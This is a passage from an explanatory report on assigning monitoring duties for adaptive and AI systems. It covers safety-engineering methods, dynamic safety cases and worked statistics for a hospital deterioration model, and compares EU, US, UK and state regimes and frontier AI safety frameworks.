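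With Type III adaptations, the designers cannot list the options beforehand, or at least cannot show that they are safe. In this version of the heater, a neural network controls the heat and the managing system changes the network's weights and structure. The managing system tests each new network in simulations of dangerous situations and installs those that pass. It then records how long the water stays within 5% of the temperature limit. If the total exceeds, say, sixty seconds in an hour, the managing system takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller.

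For each type, Diemert and Weber set out what the designers must argue and what the system must establish while it runs. The division of duties below follows from those requirements.

| Type | Who judges the change safe | When | Evidence | What remains to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no interference | Designers | Once, before use | Proof that the change cannot affect safety functions | Whether later modifications have broken the separation |
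| I: safe everywhere | Designers | Once for each option, before use | Analysis and simulation across all intended conditions | Whether the system uses only approved options and stays within those conditions |
| II: safe under conditions | Designers set the conditions; the managing system confirms them | Before use, at each change, and while the option is in use | The designers' analysis and current measurements | Whether the measurements are accurate and recent |
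| III: assessed in operation | The managing system, using a procedure the designers approved | At each change, and continually afterwards | Results of automatic tests, then safety indicators | Whether the procedure still rejects unsafe options and the fail-safe acts in time |

For a Type III adaptation, someone has to remain responsible for the test procedure after the designers have moved on. That person needs to compare the options the procedure approved with what later happened, because a record of passed tests cannot show that the tests were good enough.

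Machine learning does not by itself determine a system's class. If a learned component can only choose among ten settings that are safe everywhere, its choice may be inefficient but cannot be unsafe, and the adaptation is Type I. An organisation can therefore reduce its monitoring burden by limiting what the learned component can choose.

The hospital's model is not strictly self-adaptive, because people carry out each refit, but its monthly versions are like Type III options, since nobody could have tested them in advance. The hospital could move to Type I by approving a few fixed versions for all wards and letting the software switch between them, but the model would then stop learning from new patients. If each version were safe only for certain kinds of patients, the adaptation would be Type II, and somebody would have to check that each ward still admitted those kinds of patients.

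Diemert and Weber tested the classification only on the heater, and they acknowledge that other systems may need further types or different obligations. They also admit that the separate safety device would probably be the sensible design for a real heater, which would make the more elaborate types unnecessary.

### What the method found in three systems

Extended STPA adds a step to the analysis. After drawing the control structure, analysts classify each adaptation, and the class determines which questions they must ask. For Type II, they ask whether the monitor could record a condition late, wrongly or not at all. For Type III, they also ask whether a fail-safe action could come too late and whether the stored goals could be out of date.

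Diemert and Weber applied the method to the heater and to two test cases that other researchers had published. These were DeltaIoT, the sensor network that Gheibi and Weyns also used, and UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle.

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| DeltaIoT | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
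| UNDERSEA | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

The exercise showed that analysts can apply the method to quite different systems and find plausible hazards that start in the managing system. The counts are a poor guide to how dangerous the systems are, because Diemert and Weber recorded only one or two of the very many possible scenarios to illustrate the unsafe control actions. No second team repeated the analysis, and nobody compared the results with ordinary STPA or with failures in service. Like ordinary STPA, the method applies only at design time, and it assumes that the managing system follows the MAPE-K design.

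### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Traditionally, engineers complete it before the system enters service. A dynamic safety case links the argument's claims to measurements taken during operation, so that results that undermine a claim trigger a review of it.

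To make these links usable, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling the claims that await evidence and the assumptions that a monitor checks. When the monitor raises an alarm, an engineer can see which parts of the argument are affected. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy choose what to monitor by asking what could challenge each claim during operation. Their method resembles Leveson's search for assumptions that might fail, but it starts from the safety argument.

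*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives a worked example with invented figures. An aircraft taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images and a controller to steer it along the centre of the runway. Five barriers make the aircraft less likely to run off the side. They include a failover that is meant to disengage the network when necessary and emergency braking if the aircraft strays too far.

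In tests before deployment, the failover works 24 times out of 32, so the safety case gives it a 75% chance of working. The indicator for this barrier allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. The operator later lets the network stay engaged through larger deviations from the centreline, to free the runway sooner. The failover fails four times in the next ten operations.

Adding these results to the earlier tests gives 30 successes in 42 attempts, or 71%. The new data also suggest that the runway markings are obscured more often than the safety case assumed. Together, these revisions raise the estimated chance of running off the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which is 1.49 times the approved baseline. The failover has exceeded its limit, but the risk is still categorised as "low". Denney and Pai conclude that the operator's change may still be acceptable at this point. When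 the operator also delays the emergency braking, however, the estimate rises to about 24 in 100,000, which is fifteen times the baseline and breaches the safety target even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

Denney and Pai insist on counting the failures by the original rule even after the operator has relaxed it. If the operator could also change the definition of a failure, some or all of the four failures might disappear from the record. One weakness of the calculation is that it gives the 32 old tests more weight than the ten recent operations. The failover succeeded in only 60% of those operations, yet its estimated reliability fell only from 75% to 71%. The old tests used stricter failover settings, so there is a good argument for giving them less weight after the change. Denney and Pai say that users should recheck the statistical model as data accumulate.

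Software can repeat this calculation after every taxi operation, but somebody has to decide whether clearing the runway sooner is worth the extra risk. Denney and Pai do not say who. The person responsible for revising the safety case also needs authority over the operating rule, because correcting the safety case will not make the aircraft safer if the relaxed rule stays in force. That person should not be the manager whose results improve when aircraft clear the runway sooner. In an airline, a safety manager outside the operations department might qualify. In the hospital, the data team can supply the figures, but the clinical safety officer should decide which claims still hold.

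The owner will also need time and staff. Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) warn in *OntoGSN* that keeping such a case up to date takes substantial effort and that a badly maintained one creates false confidence. They offer software to reduce the effort, but an organisation that names an owner without freeing any of that person's time is likely to end up with an outdated case.

### The time budget

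Even the right owner with the right evidence can act too late. For monitoring to prevent a loss, the time taken to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision must be less than the time the problem takes to cause harm:

*detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm*

The heater allows two seconds for all three steps. A person could not reliably read an alarm, decide what to do and close a valve in that time, so an automatic device must have the authority to act. People can still monitor slower signs of danger, such as how long the water stays near the limit each hour. Denney and Pai similarly distinguish assessing risk during one taxi operation from revising the assessment between operations.

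Detection, decision and action must all happen before harm occurs, and different people usually control how long each takes. Detection time depends on how much evidence the monitor receives, decision time on who has authority, and action time on whether a tested fallback is ready. Designers can sometimes allow more time before harm occurs, for example by making a robot move more slowly.

In the hospital, harm builds up gradually. Suppose the model assesses 5,000 cases a week, where a case is one patient on one day. It normally gets 2% of them wrong, either by missing a deterioration or by sending a needless alert. A new version gets 3% wrong, which means 50 extra errors a week. The hospital has to set a limit on how many extra errors it will tolerate, instead of a single deadline.

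A reviewer checks 200 randomly chosen cases a week against the patients' records. The reviewer can expect to find about four errors a week at the old rate and six at the new one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. To tell the two rates apart, the hospital uses a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 3%. The standard approximation for the number of cases it needs is:

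*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.01]² ≈ 1,400

The figure 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The figure 0.01 is the difference between the two error rates. At 200 cases a week, the review takes seven weeks.

If only the safety officer's committee can order a rollback, the hospital may have to wait four weeks for the next meeting. Restoring the old version on every ward takes another week. The hospital could instead let the monitor order the rollback as soon as the test result is available. The table compares the two arrangements and shows the effect of doubling the review to 400 cases a week.

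| Cases reviewed per week | Who orders the rollback | Detection | Decision | Action | Total | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Committee | 7 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 12 weeks | 600 |
| 200 | Monitor | 7 weeks | None | 1 week | 8 weeks | 400 |
| 400 | Committee | 3.5 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week | 8.5 weeks | 425 |
| 400 | Monitor | 3.5 weeks | None | 1 week | 4.5 weeks | 225 |

Doubling the review prevents 175 errors, slightly fewer than the 200 prevented by removing the wait for the committee. If the hospital will tolerate no more than 300 extra errors, it has to do both. Giving the monitor authority to withdraw a version requires no extra reviewers, but it makes false alarms more harmful, because the monitor may withdraw a good version and the rollback may create hazards.

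The hospital could also limit how many patients a new version affects. If it first installs the version on a fifth of its wards, only ten extra errors will occur each week. Detection still takes seven weeks, provided that all 200 reviewed cases come from those wards. Including the committee's delay, the total is then 120 extra errors instead of 600. This works only if patients on the chosen wards resemble those elsewhere.

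### What the calculation assumes

These figures hold if the error rate jumps to 3% on the day of release and stays there, the reviewers judge every case correctly, and the rollback restores the old rate. The four-week wait is the worst case for a committee that meets monthly. If the result is equally likely to arrive at any point between meetings, the average wait is two weeks and the total is 500 extra errors.

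The calculation also treats the normal rate of 2% as known from long experience. If the hospital had to estimate that rate from an equally large sample of the old version's results, it would need about 3,000 cases from each version, or fifteen weeks of reviewing the new one. The hospital must also run the test only once, after collecting all the cases. A monitor who applies the same 5% test every week will raise more false alarms, so repeated checks need a test designed for them. With an 80% chance of detection, one in five versions with a 3% error rate will pass after seven weeks.

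The monthly refits are a more serious problem. When the data team is about to replace a version after four weeks, the reviewer has seen only 800 of its cases, which gives roughly a 60% chance of detecting the rise. If the reviewer combines cases from successive versions, good results from one may obscure bad results from another. Doubling the review would provide 1,600 cases a month, enough to judge each version before the next arrives. Otherwise the data team has to refit the model less often.

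Small increases in a model's error rate take much longer to detect than large ones. A rise from 2% to 5% would show up after about 190 cases, or less than a week. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 5,200 cases, or six months, and by then the model would have made about 650 extra errors.

Small losses like this can pass through an approval process one update at a time, and statisticians call the result bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several ways of approving updates to medical software, a field in which regulators can authorise some changes in advance. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control the overall rate of mistaken approvals. If each of twelve monthly refits were slightly too poor to accept, and each test had a 5% chance of passing one anyway, the chance of approving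 at least one would be about 46%. Policies that controlled the overall rate limited bio-creep and still let through most of the useful updates.

### Where the theory stops

The usual protection against bio-creep is to control errors over a series of updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the existing methods for doing this work only if the data keep the same statistical distribution. Yet many systems learn continuously because their surroundings keep changing. If the hospital begins to admit frailer patients, the old error rate may no longer be a fair standard for the new version, and the monitor will have to work out whether the model or the patients changed.

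The difficulty is greater in open settings, where a system meets things its designers could not have included in the training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends an "outer loop" for such systems, in which engineers detect novel situations, collect data on them and retrain the system. The loop depends on a novelty detector, and a learned detector may overlook differences that did not matter in its training. Engineers can test the detector on novelties they already know about, but they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the system will meet. The report also recommends that a separate team collect its own data for verification, which should at least keep the developers' omissions from carrying straight over into the tests.

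A monitor may also be unsure whether the conditions for using an option still hold. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that run-time monitors usually report only whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail, and that even a condition such as rain or darkness may be uncertain. This weakens Type II assurance, because the designers' proof applies only while the stated conditions hold. Handing control to a person is not always a safe response. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that where a handover would be impracticable or unethical, designers must plan for an autonomous system to remain safe outside its intended conditions. They list keeping such a system safe throughout its life among the problems that still need work.

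Other changes go undetected because nobody chose an indicator that would respond to them. Suppose a new version of the hospital's model sends fewer needless alerts but misses more deteriorating patients, and its total error rate stays at 2%. The test will not detect the change, even with twice as many reviewers. The patient safety nurse's separate count of missed patients may reveal the problem, but if most of those patients have one rare disease, the count may not rise enough to cross its limit.

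These problems are likely to be more severe for AI systems that have many uses and whose developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that technical and policy research was still needed on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. If a system changes faster than its monitors can gather evidence about any one version, reassigning their duties will not fix this. The organisation has to slow the changes, expose fewer people to each one, or restrict the system to already tested options.

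## What laws, standards and official guidance assign

Laws, standards and official guidance usually determine part of who monitors a system that changes during operation. Their texts are good evidence of how the drafters meant to divide the duties. They can be compared on who monitors the system, who checks the monitor, what they must record, and which changes need fresh approval. Some of the documents bind companies now, others will do so from 2027 or 2028, and several are voluntary.

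### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models carry "systemic risk", broadly the risk that the most advanced models could do harm on a large scale. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, along with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. These experts assumed the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies.

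The chapter separates four duties and describes a model arrangement for assigning them.

| Duty | What it involves | Holder in the model arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A risk or audit committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research, with parts delegated to operational managers |
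| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the risk processes, and conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Telling the supervisory board whether the processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and, as appropriate, outside auditors |

A company that adopts the whole arrangement can expect to satisfy this part of the Code, though it may divide the duties differently to suit its structure. Smaller companies may give oversight to a single board member.

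The main safeguard is the separation between the executive who owns the risk and the one who monitors it. A company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and otherwise it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also explain to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, how it reached the decision. But the Code does not specify which officer decides. Because the risk owner manages the response to serious incidents, a company could follow the Code's example arrangement and still leave the decision to withdraw a model to the executive whose product it is. The chief risk officer would then monitor the risk without the authority to order a withdrawal.

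The arrangement names no deputies either, but it requires the company to give every holder suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The hospital's responsibility table did not include this requirement.

Most of the written record is in two documents. The company's framework describes its risk processes and who is responsible for them, and its report on each model explains why the risks are acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. These conditions are similar to the assumptions that Leveson asks engineers to write down.

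Other grounds for an update include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model. If the company deliberately changes a model already on sale, it must complete a full new risk assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers an unplanned change, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". It must send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed.

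The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether a change is "material" enough to reconsider that decision. The AI Office does not approve the release in the usual sense. It normally receives the report by the day of release, and it may accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest.

Under the Code, companies should give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They may not normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within set periods: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the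 company learns that its model was involved, so a company that detects incidents late because of poor monitoring could still meet every deadline.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are mandatory. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance by other suitable means and that the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. The drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people to use these powers well, and recommended expanding its safety unit to 100 staff. They had drafted four separate monitoring duties for companies, but complained that within the Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

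### Provider and deployer in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether the system still complies with the law. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

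According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and put competent people in charge of oversight. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use.

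This division follows from what each party can see. A provider with fifty customers can notice a fault that occurs once a year at each site, while a deployer knows whether its own staff have begun to ignore the system's warnings. Neither can do the other's job, so each relies on the other to share what it finds. The minimum period for keeping logs may be too short for slow changes. In the earlier hospital calculation, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 2.5% took about six months to detect. A hospital that deleted its logs at the earliest permitted date would be losing records of the first cases just as the problem became detectable.

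If a hospital builds its own high-risk model and puts it into service, it is both provider and deployer. It then receives its own reports, and the two roles are separate only if the hospital separates them internally.

After a "substantial modification", a provider must put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

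If another company makes the modification, it becomes the provider and takes over the monitoring duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the July 2026 amendments to the Act, which require the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. In terms of the control loop, the original provider passes on its process model with the duty. The obligation does not apply if the original provider had clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, so the new provider could end up monitoring a system whose weaknesses only the original provider knows.

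National market surveillance authorities check most providers and deployers. Since the amendments, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect providers' premises and recover the cost of enforcement from those that break the rules. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can ask the Office to act. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will, and a developer that replaces its model every few months may have done so by then.

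### New dates for the AI Act

The amendments also postponed most of the high-risk duties. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the final text fixed the length of the delay, whereas the Commission had proposed tying it to the readiness of supporting measures. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

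Article 26 is among the postponed provisions. It is less clear whether Article 72 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. If that is right, those providers must already collect data to check their compliance with requirements that do not yet apply to them.

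The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the monitors more time, partly because, according to its recitals, technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the supervisory and assessment bodies that would check them.

The rules for the monitoring plan have also become less prescriptive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, including a list of what each plan must contain. The amended Act calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Providers of recruitment software will have three months to use it before their duties begin.

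### Approving changes in advance

In 2022 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (reissued in August 2025), divides a plan into three parts.

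The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. It should state whether people or the software will make them, and whether they will apply to every device or only to devices at some sites. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage its data, retrain the model, test the result against criteria fixed beforehand and release the update. It also covers how the manufacturer will then tell users, monitor performance and, if an update performs badly, return to the previous version. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

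Suppose a company sold the hospital's deterioration model as a medical device. Its plan might permit monthly refits on records from adult wards, provided each version found at least as many deteriorating patients as the first authorised version. The company could send a refit that passed this test straight to the wards, but it could not use one that failed, even if it believed that fewer needless alerts made up for the extra missed patients. Extending the model to children would fall outside the plan, because the device must keep its intended use.

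This is a way of approving what Diemert and Weber call a Type III adaptation. The regulator examines the test procedure once, and the manufacturer then applies it to later versions. The FDA's authorisation does not guarantee that the chosen criteria will still be right in five years.

The manufacturer is also the first to judge whether a change falls outside the plan. If it does, the ordinary rules apply, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission. A change to the plan itself generally needs one too. The FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records and receives reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but it does not review each update. A manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks selling the device illegally, so it has reason to keep careful records and perhaps to interpret the plan broadly.

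Changes that the manufacturer did not make are harder to catch. If the hospital admits frailer patients or its laboratory alters the units of a blood test, the software has not changed, so no rule about modifications applies. The hospital's staff are best placed to notice, but the plan belongs to the manufacturer. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce a case that anyone connects with the device.

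### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and calculate how much capital they need, and their supervisors have long asked who checks those models. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*. The statement took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

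The board approves the bank's overall approach, and a named senior manager is accountable for it. Each model's owners and developers are responsible for its condition. Separate validators monitor the owners by reviewing the model before use and periodically afterwards. Internal audit monitors the validators as part of examining whether the whole arrangement works. Banks must also keep an inventory of their models.

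A model that recalibrates itself is hard to fit into this arrangement because validators approve a specific version. They would never finish if they had to review every small adjustment, but unreviewed adjustments could add up to a large departure from the version they approved. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand how much accumulated recalibration counts as a material change, and its monitoring has to measure how far the model has moved from the last validated version. The hospital compares each refit with the first approved version for the same reason.

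On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. These people need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to have an effect. Checking for all three is a fuller test of a monitor than checking for a separate reporting line. A respected expert close to the developers may pass when a junior validator in an independent department does not.

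The guidance gives more weight to how rigorous validation is than to where validators sit in the organisation. It asks banks to state who is responsible for each stage of a model's life and to address conflicts of interest between developers and validators. Internal audit should assess whether the process is rigorous without repeating the validation. If a model's performance departs meaningfully from expectations, the bank should consider whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation is complete, but should tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

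The guidance has less force for systems that adapt, for two reasons. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and quickly changing, and it refers banks to their general risk management for these systems. It is also unenforceable, and the agencies state that departing from it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that criticism will follow only where poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another rule. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, including those they excluded.

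### Self-driving vehicles

In most of these regimes, the authorities check a company's monitoring. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires the government to monitor the systems themselves. Each self-driving vehicle must have an authorised company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for keeping its driving safe and legal. When no human driver is in charge, a licensed operator also has duties.

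The transport secretary must arrange to monitor and assess the general performance of authorised vehicles and publish reports on the findings. Government inspectors can investigate what went wrong in an incident without deciding who was to blame, a separation Leveson recommends. If a vehicle no longer meets the standard, the secretary can change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The secretary therefore has both feedback from many companies' vehicles and the authority to take them off the road.

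The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, including how the authorities will treat software updates. The government has planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027. Existing vehicle rules suggest a likely approach. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires a manufacturer to work out whether an update affects any system that the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authorities before releasing the update. As with medical devices, the company that wants the change is the first to judge whether it needs permission.

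### A management standard for any organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how organisations should manage the AI they build or use. It is voluntary, but customers may ask for it, and certification bodies can audit organisations against it. Under the standard, top management must assign and communicate the relevant roles, including responsibility and authority for making sure that the management system meets the standard and for reporting on how well it is working. The organisation must also decide what to monitor, how and when, and keep evidence of the results.

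Internal audits and regular reviews by top management serve as checks, and the auditors must be impartial. An annex of recommended controls covers the operation and monitoring of individual AI systems, a way for staff to report concerns, and the division of responsibilities with suppliers and customers. Organisations must repeat their risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

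The standard has to apply to hospitals as well as software companies, so it sets no limits and doesn't specify which officers are responsible. An auditor can confirm that a hospital has assigned someone to monitor its model and that this person keeps records. The hospital still decides whether three missed patients a week is a sensible limit. A certificate is therefore better evidence that someone has a duty to monitor the model than that the monitoring would catch a dangerous version.

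### Auditors and boards for frontier AI

Most American states have no law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. California and New York require large developers to publish information about their safety practices, and in 2026 Illinois went further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work.

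Each large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and update it every year. The framework must cover, among other things, internal governance and the risks of models that the developer uses only in-house (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, but it does not need state approval for the model.

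Illinois's AI safety law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and reviews the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published material, according to Wilson Sonsini.

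Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires developers to run an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an employee who raises a concern receives monthly updates, and officers and directors receive a summary of the reports every quarter. This lets a warning reach the board without going through the executive responsible for the model.

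These provisions are stronger than those in most voluntary schemes, but they still have weaknesses. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so Leveson's worry that outside firms soften their findings to keep a customer applies even if the auditor has no financial interest in the usual sense. The audit also mainly tests compliance. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", so a developer that wrote lenient limits into its own framework might pass. Because the audit is annual, it is better suited to reviewing the company's procedure for approving changes than to reviewing each change.

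On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four layers correspond closely to operating, monitoring, and monitoring the monitors. Companies are to keep internal controls that monitor their models during training and deployment. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator is then to make its own assessment. An independent board committee is to "oversee and receive reports from" the staff and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

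The board committee therefore has to follow up on what the audits find, which Union Carbide failed to do at Bhopal. The accord does not specify any documents, any deadlines, or which changes would require a new assessment, and it gives nobody explicit power to withdraw a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also sets up no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now the companies that will be audited are also deciding what the auditors should look for.

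The accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (26 October 2026), notes that the accord's signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the same principles, and California has enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. If other states accept that process, it could partly settle who is qualified to check a developer, but not who should pay.

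### Duties on paper and duties performed

A rule that gives a company a monitoring duty does not ensure that anyone performs it. Correct documents did not protect the Moerdijk plant. Similarly, an AI developer could appoint a chief risk officer under the Code of Practice and overrule that officer each time a release was due, and its published framework would look the same as that of a company that listened to its risk officer.

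Some rules ask for evidence of what companies do in practice. The Code suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel able to raise concerns and whether managers act on internal reports. Its incident reports must describe the chain of events, any safeguards that failed and the company's response. These reports would reveal far more about a monitor than an organisation chart does, but they go to the authorities and cover occasions when something has already gone wrong. Illinois's audits should provide a more regular check, but the law does not require the first ones until 2028.

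The absence of a legal duty is equally weak evidence of what organisations do. American banks may keep validating their models thoroughly under unenforceable guidance, because bad models lose money. Finding out whether organisations perform their duties requires observation, experiments and records of failures.

The regimes differ most in the last two columns of the table below. Nearly all require one party to monitor and another to check. Only a few state in advance which changes must wait for a new decision, and even fewer assign that decision to anyone outside the company.

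| Regime | Who monitors | Who checks the monitor | What they must write down | What change triggers fresh approval | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | An executive separate from research and products | Internal audit, board committee, AI Office | Risk framework, model reports, incident reports | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence; the company reassesses the risk itself | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
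| EU AI Act, provider | The provider, throughout the system's life | National authorities or the AI Office | Monitoring plan and technical documentation | A substantial modification outside the documented plan | In force, with most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, deployer | Competent staff of the organisation using the system | National authorities, and the AI Office where the deployer is also the provider | Logs, for at least six months | No routine approval; the deployer suspends use if it suspects a risk | Postponed to the same dates |
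| FDA change control plans | The manufacturer | The FDA, through authorisation, inspections and incident reports | Planned modifications, protocol, impact assessment, test results | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and most changes to the plan itself | Guidance of August 2025 under a 2022 law |
| UK bank models (SS1/23) | Model owners and validators | Internal audit, the board, the regulator | Model inventory, validation and monitoring records | A material change, as the bank defines it | In effect since May 2024 |
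| US bank models | People whom each bank names | Internal audit, where the bank uses it for this | Inventory and documentation, as the bank sees fit | No fixed trigger; poor performance should prompt a review | Unenforceable guidance of April 2026; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised company and the government | The transport secretary and inspectors | Information that regulations require, and public reports on performance | Left to regulations | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
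| ISO/IEC 42001 | People whom top management assigns | Internal auditors, management review, certification body | Roles, risk assessments, monitoring results | A significant change prompts a new risk assessment | Voluntary standard |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, under its own framework | An independent auditor, every year | Framework, transparency reports, audit summary | A new or substantially modified model needs a report but no state approval | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
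| White House accord | Company staff who run the internal controls | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, a board committee | Reports to the board committee | None stated | Voluntary |

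## What AI developers publish, and what hazard analysts found missing

The laws leave most decisions about an advanced AI model to the company that built it, so much of the safety control structure is inside a few companies. Outsiders know it mainly from the safety frameworks these companies publish, which describe the dangers each company will look for and who decides what to do about them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

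### Officers and bodies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude models. The version that took effect on 8 July gives the widest set of duties to a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, interprets it where it is unclear, and handles reports that colleagues have broken it.

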